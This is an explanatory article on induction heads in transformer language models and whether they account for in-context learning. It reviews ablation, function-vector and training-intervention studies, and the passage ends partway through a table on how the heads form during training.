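The researchers tested the translation head by giving the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model processed the sentence in one language, the head attended to the word in an earlier language that matched the meaning of the next word, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. The head's direct effect on the logits favoured the correct translation overall, but not at every word. The researchers suspected that later layers process its output further, which would fit its low copying score.

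The pattern-matching head was tested on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. To predict it, the model had to find an earlier line of the same type. About 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to correct positions, compared with roughly 25% if it had been spread evenly over the numbers. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it.

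These are selected examples, which Olsson and colleagues called anecdotal, but they show that one head can copy random tokens exactly and match more abstract patterns. The researchers suggested two explanations. Exact copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Alternatively, the head may copy exactly when it reads token embeddings directly, and loosely when it reads the output of earlier layers that represent an English word and its French equivalent in the same way.

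A more systematic study has since found that different heads do much of this work. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took a head's output from just before the second occurrence of a word and inserted it into a run in which the word had not occurred earlier. They then checked whether this raised the probability of the word's second token, such as "ax" in "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If it did, the head had probably carried the whole word, because an ordinary induction head would supply only "w".

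They call heads that do this "concept induction heads" and those that copy one token at a time "token induction heads". In each model, few heads ranked near the top for both kinds. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as expected, while concept induction heads tended to attend to the end of the next word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or convert. In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing the token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense tokens and left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because either kind of head was enough. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated word for word.

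Two other models behaved similarly, but removing token heads had less clear effects in the fourth, Pythia 6.9B. Some heads also showed both attention patterns to some degree. So the versatile heads that Olsson and colleagues described exist, but a high prefix-matching score poorly predicts which heads a model needs for translation.

### What MLP layers hide

The small models of Elhage and colleagues can be interpreted because, once the attention is fixed, each token's effect on the logits is a product of known matrices. This is no longer true when a model has MLP layers, because they are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 1 if a particular feature is present and 0 if not. Either feature alone gives 0, but both together give 1. The effect of the first feature depends on whether the second is present, so a table can't list it on its own.

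An induction head's queries and keys may contain the output of earlier MLP layers, so researchers can't tell from the attention weights alone which properties of the text it matches. Later MLP layers may also transform what it copies, so its OV circuit doesn't show its full effect on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues reported little progress in understanding the neurons in MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Olsson and colleagues could not fully work out the mechanism of any induction head in a model with MLP layers, including the translation and pattern-matching heads, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. Barez and colleagues still describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex than the two-head circuit.

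Researchers can still test parts of the account by ablation. If induction heads in larger models also depend on previous-token heads, removing the previous-token heads should destroy induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests this in three models by removing eight or nine previous-token heads and measuring how often the model's top prediction is correct on an artificial induction task.

| Model | Nothing removed | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
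|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The results for Pythia and OLMo fit the prediction, since removing random heads did no harm. In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the damage that removing previous-token heads did, so the drop is weak evidence about previous-token heads. All three models were right less than 5% of the time before any heads were removed, so their accuracy could not fall far.

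## Why were induction heads thought to produce in-context learning?

Induction heads can continue sequences that never occurred in training, which makes them a plausible explanation for how language models learn from their prompts. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might be responsible for "the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformers, through looser matching as well as exact copying. The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and published it partly so that others could test the idea more rigorously.

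### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two different things. Many of them mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. The usual measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right. Olsson and colleagues did not use this measure. They compared how well a model predicts tokens late in a text and early in it, whatever the text is about:

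token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

The name comes from Yin and Steinhardt. The 2022 study called it the "in-context learning score" and subtracted in the opposite order, which gives negative numbers. It averaged the losses over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. The loss is a natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. If a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4, and the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 is about 1.49).

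Studying loss by position comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that loss falls steadily with position, following a power law, and that models learn to use nearby tokens before distant ones. Olsson and colleagues preferred this approach because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher chooses, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular ability. The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens was somewhat arbitrary, but the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th, and the 500th is near the end of the sample.

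### The models and the six arguments

The study covered 34 transformers, each trained once, and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Most of the evidence comes from three groups of models.

| Models | Layers | Checkpoints per model | Head ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | 200 | Yes |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 | 200 | Yes |
| Large (13 million to 13 billion parameters) | 4 to 40 | 14 or 15 | No |

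The researchers also trained small models on a different collection of text and a few models with modified attention. They left the large models out of the ablations because larger models have more heads to remove and each removal takes more computation to test. They estimated that a full set of ablations takes about 21 times as much computation for a model ten times as large.

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments and rated how well each supported two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. Their ratings for the stronger claim are below, with a dash where they gave none.

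| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 2. Changing when the heads can form changes when in-context learning appears | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| 4. The same heads also do more abstract things | – | – | Plausibility |
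| 5. The heads' mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak | – | – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

### A sudden change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. For the large models, this window was perhaps 1% to 2% of training. After the window, predictions kept improving beyond about the 50th token of a text, where they had largely stopped improving before.

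Induction heads appeared in the same period of training, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly. The overall training loss also fell more steeply during this period than before or after, which made a small bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a phase change and compared it to ice melting.

The one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss and never developed much of a token-loss difference. This fits the proof that a single layer must be very large to do the induction task. Sanford and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on a version of the task, while two-layer ones learned it.

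To see how much the models' predictions changed overall, the 2022 study recorded each checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, all taken from different texts. Principal component analysis reduced each checkpoint's list of losses to two numbers, so each model's training could be plotted as a path. The paths of all but the one-layer models turned sharply during the phase change.

After the phase change, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* was much better at predicting "leys" in a later mention of the Dursleys. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The error is stronger evidence for induction heads than the success is, since an induction head would cause it, whereas a general improvement in prediction should have helped with both names. But the researchers offered the passage only as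 an illustration.

All of this evidence is correlational, and it is weaker for the large models. The small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, but the large models' checkpoints came at doubling intervals. One was at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next was at 4.3 billion or later, so two changes a billion tokens apart could have looked simultaneous.

The models were also not fully independent, because all those trained on a given dataset received the same texts in the same order. However, the small models trained only on books went through the same change. The researchers saw no sign that a scheduled change in the training settings had caused it. But elsewhere they put the phase change in small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the step size was still rising.

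Olsson and colleagues themselves raised another possibility, that the heads and the improvement had a common cause. Models might learn at this point to combine components in different layers, which would allow induction heads to form along with other mechanisms that use the prompt.

### Induction in a single layer

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture. An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer because its keys must contain information about the previous token. The researchers built this information into the keys with a modification they called smeared keys:

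new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose "sat" follows "cat" in a text and σ(α) is 0.1. The new key at "sat" is then one tenth the key for "sat" and nine tenths the key for "cat". When "cat" appears again, its query matches this key. The head attends to "sat" and copies "sat" rather than "cat", because the values are unchanged. The proof about one-layer transformers doesn't apply, since it assumes that a key doesn't depend on the neighbouring token.

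If induction heads produce most in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If the heads are only one of several causes, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues write that this also holds for larger models, but they present smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and they rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

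The experiment helps with the question of a common cause, because a one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers, so a general ability to do so can't have produced its improvement. But smeared keys let a head use the previous token in any way, not only to match it with the current one. For example, a head could learn to attend to whatever follows "Mr" and so find names. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that keys with information about the previous token are enough for the improvement than that exact copying is responsible for all of it.

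*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later proposed improving language models in a similar way, by mixing both the keys and the values with those of the previous token.

### Removing heads from small models

The study's strongest evidence came from ablations, in which the researchers set one head's output to zero, ran the model on the same texts and calculated how the difference in token loss changed.

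Removing a head can also change where later heads attend, so the researchers ran each model twice. They recorded all the attention patterns in the first run, then reused them in the second run with one head's output set to zero. Removing a previous-token head therefore left the induction heads' attention intact, even though that attention normally depends on the previous-token head. The test measured what a head's output adds to the prediction, directly or through the values of later heads, but not how it affects where those heads attend.

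From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models. The researchers also compared how individual token losses changed when they removed a head with how those losses changed over the phase change. Removing an induction head pushed the losses in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

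Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, which by this measure means more in-context learning. But the difference can grow even when the model's predictions get worse. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 2.7 at the 500th. The model now predicts both tokens worse, yet the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the earlier text, so when the model gets worse at using general knowledge, using the earlier text makes up for more of the damage.

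A few heads did not fit the pattern. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. The researchers could not explain either result.

The results are easiest to interpret in attention-only models because all in-context learning there must come from the attention heads, and the heads' contributions to the logits are additive, apart from a rescaling step.

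In models with MLP layers, removing a head may disrupt later neurons, and a neuron that uses two heads may work reasonably well with either one. Olsson and colleagues therefore rated the ablations in these models as strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they produce most of it.

### From copying to more general learning

Literal repetition seems too narrow to account for most of what a large model learns from its prompt, so the study also reported induction heads that translate and match patterns. These examples make it plausible that induction heads explain much more than repetition, but they cover only a few tasks, and the researchers didn't remove the heads to see whether the model needed them. Feucht and colleagues have since argued that heads that copy whole words may matter more broadly for in-context learning than heads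 that copy single tokens.

The mechanism gives another reason to expect induction heads to contribute to in-context learning. An induction head can help only if the current token has occurred before, which becomes more likely as the text gets longer. If tokens occurred independently, a token that makes up 1 in 200 of those in ordinary text would have appeared earlier about 22% of the time when it came up at position 50, and about 92% of the time at position 500. A working induction head should therefore lower the loss more at the 500th token than at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues compared this to nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past case and improve as the number of cases grows.

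They rated this as strong evidence that induction heads contribute something in small models and medium evidence that they do so in large ones, but it doesn't show how much the heads contribute. For two-layer attention-only models, they could infer a little more by elimination. The only other candidates they saw were simpler copying heads, but one-layer models also have these and never develop the large token-loss difference.

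If induction heads matter this much, the order of words in a prompt should matter too, because the heads depend on which token followed which. Olsson and colleagues cite O'Connor and Andreas, who found that keeping the words in order was important. In some of the same experiments, however, removing every word except the nouns improved the loss, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only when the model was retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small enough that they might be due to chance variation between training runs.

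### From small models to large ones

The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Every model with more than one layer went through the phase change, formed induction heads and gained about the same token-loss difference. If large models worked differently, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, called this argument "kind of cheating" because it only extends the other five to larger models. Nanda thought it was correct but shouldn't have been listed as a separate argument.

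Olsson and colleagues considered other composed heads the most compelling alternative explanation. Heads in different layers can work together to do things other than induction, and a large model has many more heads to combine. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, compared with 24 in the small two-layer models. If all such combinations form during the phase change, the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do in models above some size. The smeared-key experiment can't rule this out, because a one-layer model has no composed heads.

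### The same difference at every size

The researchers were surprised that the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model after the phase change, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. The difference stayed about the same for the rest of training. They tried other pairs of positions, up to the 8,192nd token, and the models still differed only slightly.

Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A small model's loss might fall from 3.9 at the 50th token to 3.5 at the 500th, while a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2, a drop of 0.4 nats in both cases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had also found that larger models improve faster at early tokens. Olsson and colleagues thought the 0.4 nats were probably harder to gain from a lower starting loss, since the large model has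 already used the easier clues. They could not explain why the greater ability of large models would offset this difficulty so exactly.

The constant value makes the measure less informative, even though it may seem to support extrapolating from small models. A large model could use additional mechanisms to gain its harder 0.4 nats and still have the same total. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the case for induction heads stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training. They also cite evidence that the ability to do arithmetic can change abruptly with model size. The token-loss difference hardly changes with size, so it misses this change in ability.

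A larger difference doesn't necessarily mean a better model either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard language model with one that runs a block of its layers twice. The second model had a larger token-loss difference, but its loss started higher and was still higher at the end of the text.

### What the 2022 evidence left to be tested

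In small attention-only models, the ablations, the timing and the known mechanism together are convincing evidence that induction heads are the main source of the token-loss difference. In small models with MLP layers, induction heads clearly contribute and may well contribute most. In the large models, researchers knew that induction heads form at about the same time as the token-loss difference rises, but nobody had removed the heads to measure the effect.

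The study also barely examined few-shot accuracy. The closest it came was examining a pattern-matching head that attended to earlier examples of the same type, which does not measure how many answers the model gets right. To test the hypothesis in the usual sense of "in-context learning", researchers would have to remove induction heads from larger models, measure both few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference, and compare the damage with that from removing other kinds of heads.

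## Has the link to in-context learning held up in larger models?

The link has held up only in part. Induction heads still do much of the copying in models with billions of parameters, and the first few-shot tests in large models seemed to support the original hypothesis. Later experiments, however, suggest that few-shot accuracy comes mainly from another kind of attention head.

### Large effects on pattern tasks

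In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have about 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared the damage with that caused by removing random heads in the same layers.

Their pattern tasks used arbitrary labels, so the model had to learn from the prompt. In one task, four letters that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and random letters had the label "Bar". In another, the label was "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never shared a word with the question, so exact matching of words was not enough. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B gave these results, where guessing would score 50%:

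| Task | Nothing removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

On ordinary language tasks, removing the heads brought few-shot performance close to that of prompts without examples. Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. This alone lowered accuracy to 58.7% on repeated letters and 82.2% on word pairs, so losing the information from those positions caused much of the drop in accuracy.

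Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, used similar tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured recall, the share of pattern-containing sequences that the model labelled correctly. Removing one induction head made little difference, but removing three or more lowered recall by 75% to 77% on the letter tasks. The model also produced broken output after some removals, so part of the drop in recall may reflect general damage to the model rather than a specific failure to learn from examples.

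### How to find a function-vector head

Neither of these studies checked whether the heads they removed also did something else. Suppose a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", then ends with "big". A head could help the model answer "small" without copying any word, by adding a vector to the residual stream that means roughly "give the opposite". Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found evidence of such vectors, called function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' method to look for the heads that add them.

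1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average the head's output. The particular words vary from prompt to prompt, so what remains in the average is mostly information about the task.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, but replace the head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

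In symbols, if ā is the head's average output for the task, then

function-vector score = P(right answer, with output ā) − P(right answer, with the head's own output)

with both probabilities measured on the shuffled prompt. If the probability of "small" is 4% on the shuffled prompt and 10% after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over many prompts and tasks, and kept these tasks separate from the 19 on which they later tested few-shot accuracy.

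To check that the heads carry useful information, they added up the average outputs of the top 2% and inserted the sum into the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost through shuffling.

### Why the two kinds of head are correlated

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be slightly deeper in the network than induction heads.

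Yet the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had prefix-matching scores at around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. A function-vector head at the 95th percentile for prefix matching would not be in the top 2%, but removing the top 5% of induction heads would probably remove it too.

The correlation may come from how these heads develop during training. In Pythia checkpoints, many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high prefix-matching scores earlier, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their prefix-matching scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied.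 Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low prefix-matching scores still harms in-context learning a lot. Their preferred explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high prefix-matching scores.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score, ignoring overlap between the two sets. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, much as in the earlier studies, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more and the effects of removing them became more similar.

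They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of heads of the other kind.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | About the same harm as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger drop in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | A large drop | The smaller drop in models above 345 million parameters |

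In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, but the gap between them widened with model size. For the token-loss difference, the gap narrowed in larger models.

In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. The 2022 ablations found their clearest effects in small models, but they removed one head at a time and held all attention patterns fixed, so the results are not directly comparable.

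The test also cannot rule out a role for copying in heads that do both jobs, because sparing the top function-vector heads spares any copying they do. The results show only that a model can lose most of its other induction heads and still do these tasks. The evidence for function-vector heads is stronger, because removing them hurts performance even when the top induction heads remain.

A group of heads can also have little overall effect because its members' effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that are sensitive to the example labels in three Pythia models and found that some lower the probability of the right answer. Removing these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on two kinds of rule-learning task. In one case, removing only the helpful heads and removing only the harmful heads had large, opposite effects on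 the model's preference for the right answer, while removing both had almost no effect. The same could be true of induction heads, so even if removing a group of them has about the same effect as removing random heads, some heads in the group may still matter.

### What a difference between losses leaves out

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison on their standard 3-billion-parameter model, the variant that runs a block of layers twice, and a variant that starts training with four layers and grows by copying blocks of them. In all three models, few-shot performance fell more without function-vector heads than without induction heads, while the token-loss difference fell more without induction heads.

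They also measured the damage at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly steady amount, whereas the damage from removing induction heads grew with position. Invented numbers show how this affects the token-loss difference:

| Heads removed | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
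| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Here, removing the function-vector heads worsens predictions at both positions more than removing the induction heads does, but it leaves the token-loss difference unchanged. Similarly, in the standard 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting late tokens. A large effect on the token-loss difference therefore shows that a head becomes more useful as the text gets longer, not that it is the most useful head late in the text.

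When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads while sparing function-vector heads, the two variants lost more few-shot performance than the standard model. So even among models of the same size, how much a model relies on each kind of head depends partly on how it was built.

### Metric, overlap and size

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from earlier ones: the measure of in-context learning, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and the size of the models. The measure explains most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference. Size may also contribute, since the 2022 ablations covered only small models.

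Neither explains the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. Overlap could explain them, because the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score may well include some that also carry function vectors. The choice of task may matter too, because in the pattern tasks the right answer, "Foo" or "Bar", is already in the prompt and a head can copy it. If a model is asked for the capital of Egypt after examples from Greece and China, it can't copy the answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

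The experiment that blocked only the induction pattern may not count against overlap as an explanation, even though it left the heads otherwise intact, because function-vector heads may need to attend to the same positions. In Wang's study, the helpful heads gave 34% to 52% of their attention to the labels of the examples. In the pattern tasks, these labels are the tokens that follow earlier colons, which are the positions an induction pattern attends to from the final colon. Blocking that attention could therefore disable both mechanisms. A better test would repeat the pattern tasks while leaving the function-vector heads intact.

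### Training a model without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues changed the training instead of removing heads afterwards (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025, revised 2026). They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they omitted the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. They call this method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

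In "cat sat mat cat sat", the loss on the second "sat" is left out because "sat" has already followed "cat" once. The loss on the second "cat" is kept because "cat" has not followed "mat" before. The model still receives every token as input, but it is no longer trained to predict repeated pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever scored above 0.8 for prefix matching, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
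| Picking the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| 34 tasks whose answers need not be in the prompt | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at copying random sequences. To check whether training on fewer tokens explained the drop, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens masked at random. Its copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The control stopped a quarter of the way through the main training run, so it is weaker evidence about the final few-shot scores.

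The comparison of 22.1% with 15.1% needs some care, because the test penalises copying as well as measuring whether the model has learned the task. When none of the examples has the right label, a model that copies a label from the prompt must be wrong. On a sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% under this condition. Tasks whose answers would rarely be in the examples anyway give a cleaner comparison. The Hapax model put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and translated single words into English correctly 6.1% of the time, against 4.3%.

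The main result comes from one training run for each method. Two further pairs of runs, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed similar trends. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the one trained with Hapax scored 25.2% on the usual prompts and the one trained without it scored 23.0%. But many of the individual scores are very low, and these small models may not be representative of stronger ones.

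The Hapax model also kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying ability, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn such tasks without many strong induction heads, but not that it can do so with none. A stricter version also masked near matches, bringing the total to 52.5% of all tokens, and cut copying by 89%. Its accuracy on the 34 tasks with the usual prompts was only 10.9%. The loss of copying and the loss of other useful training signal may both have contributed.

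The token-loss difference rose abruptly in the ordinary model, as it had in 2022, but not in the Hapax model, although both began to learn the 34 tasks at about the same time. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only positions where copying could not predict the token, the abrupt rise disappeared from the ordinary model too. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw was therefore probably the start of copying rather than of in-context learning in general.

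### Training a model to copy more

If induction heads limit few-shot learning, a model with more practice at copying might learn better from its prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into the training text, each containing 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. In other versions, the second half was sometimes or always in reverse order. The snippets were frequent at first and became rarer, and the researchers trained all models of a given size with the same amount of computation.

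In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. Performance on standard few-shot tests hardly changed. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model with repeated snippets averaged 23.9, against 23.6 for the model trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model did better than the repeated-snippet model on a set of simple tasks such as picking a word from a list. But it also had more heads with signs of induction, 12 against 6, so the results at this largest size don't show what happens when induction increases.

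The snippets also replaced some natural text, and the models that received them were worse at predicting ordinary text. This loss could have offset a benefit from better copying. The study is evidence that strong prefix-matching scores do not guarantee useful few-shot learning, but it is weaker evidence that induction heads have no effect on few-shot learning.

Sabry and Belz's ablations found a clear effect. In the models trained only on natural text, removing the strongest induction head in each layer lowered accuracy on the simple tasks by 15% to 23% relative to the intact model. Removing random heads lowered it by about 4% in the two larger models and raised it by 17% in the smallest, a sign that the measurements were noisy. The ablations did not exclude induction heads that also act as function-vector heads, and some of the tasks have their answers in the prompt, so the drop could come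 from that overlap, from the loss of copying, or from both.

### How many heads does copying need?

The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the number removed. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed only the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and measured how well the models then completed repeated sequences. The effect stood out from that of 24 random heads in three models (OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M) but was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family.

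Removing the whole MLP block in the same layer reduced copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. Copying therefore also depends on neurons, which the attention-only models of 2021 did not have. The result does not show that neurons do the matching, because an MLP block in this model has roughly 16 times as many weights as one attention head, and later layers may need its output for many other reasons.

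A weak effect from one head may also mean that others can replace it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the benefit models get from repetition in a text by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model. The smallest reductions were in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other heads compensated.

When researchers remove more heads, copying breaks down in larger models too. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a model recalls a list from its prompt. When researchers removed 50 induction heads from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that it followed one recalled item with the next on the list fell from 0.98 to 0.28. With 50 random heads removed instead, it was still 0.90. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*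 (2025) reports removing every induction head from three models that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion became much worse but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the prompt.

### What survives of the original hypothesis

The best defence of the 2022 hypothesis is that repetition is common, which makes copying a large part of what a language model does with its context. Nearly a third of the tokens in the Hapax experiment completed a pair that had already occurred in the same text. After 5,000 steps, the Hapax model's average loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random masking.

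That gap somewhat overstates the value of copying. When the Hapax model is trained, a token after a repeated "cat" counts toward the loss only if it did not follow "cat" before, so the model learns to avoid repetition. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. Even so, copying does seem to produce most in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference.

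The other part of the defence is that induction may matter during training even if a finished model no longer depends on it. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas strong function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. If many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, induction could still be an important step towards few-shot learning. The Hapax results weaken this argument, because function-vector heads formed in a model with far fewer strong induction heads, but they do not rule it out, since some prefix matching remained.

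A defender could also widen the definition of an induction head, but including function-vector heads would make the hypothesis much harder to test. Olsson and colleagues always allowed for looser copying, which covers the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found. A function-vector head does something different, because its average output can help a model with a task even when the examples in the prompt no longer show that task.

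The evidence still supports the claim that induction heads are a main mechanism for copying from the prompt, and that copying accounts for most of the token-loss difference. Induction heads may also matter a great deal for few-shot tasks whose answers are in the prompt. The evidence does not support the broader claim that they produce most few-shot learning in large models, because tasks that require a new answer depend mainly on function-vector heads.

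## When and why do induction heads form during training?

Induction heads appear within a short stretch of training, after a period in which the model seems to make no progress towards them. This is largely because the circuit needs two heads that depend on each other. An induction head matches records that a previous-token head writes, and no component uses those records until an induction head exists. Strengthening either head alone therefore barely lowers the loss, so gradient descent improves each one only slowly until the other partly works.

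A model with two numbers shows the effect. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head and b the strength of the induction head, and suppose that copying works only as well as their product:

loss = ½(1 − ab)²

slope of the loss for a = −b(1 − ab)

If b is 0.01, the slope for a is no steeper than 0.01, however useful a would eventually be. In the table, a and b both start at 0.01, and each changes at a rate equal to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. The last column repeats the calculation with b fixed at 1.

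| Time | ab when both learn | Loss when both learn | Loss when b is fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
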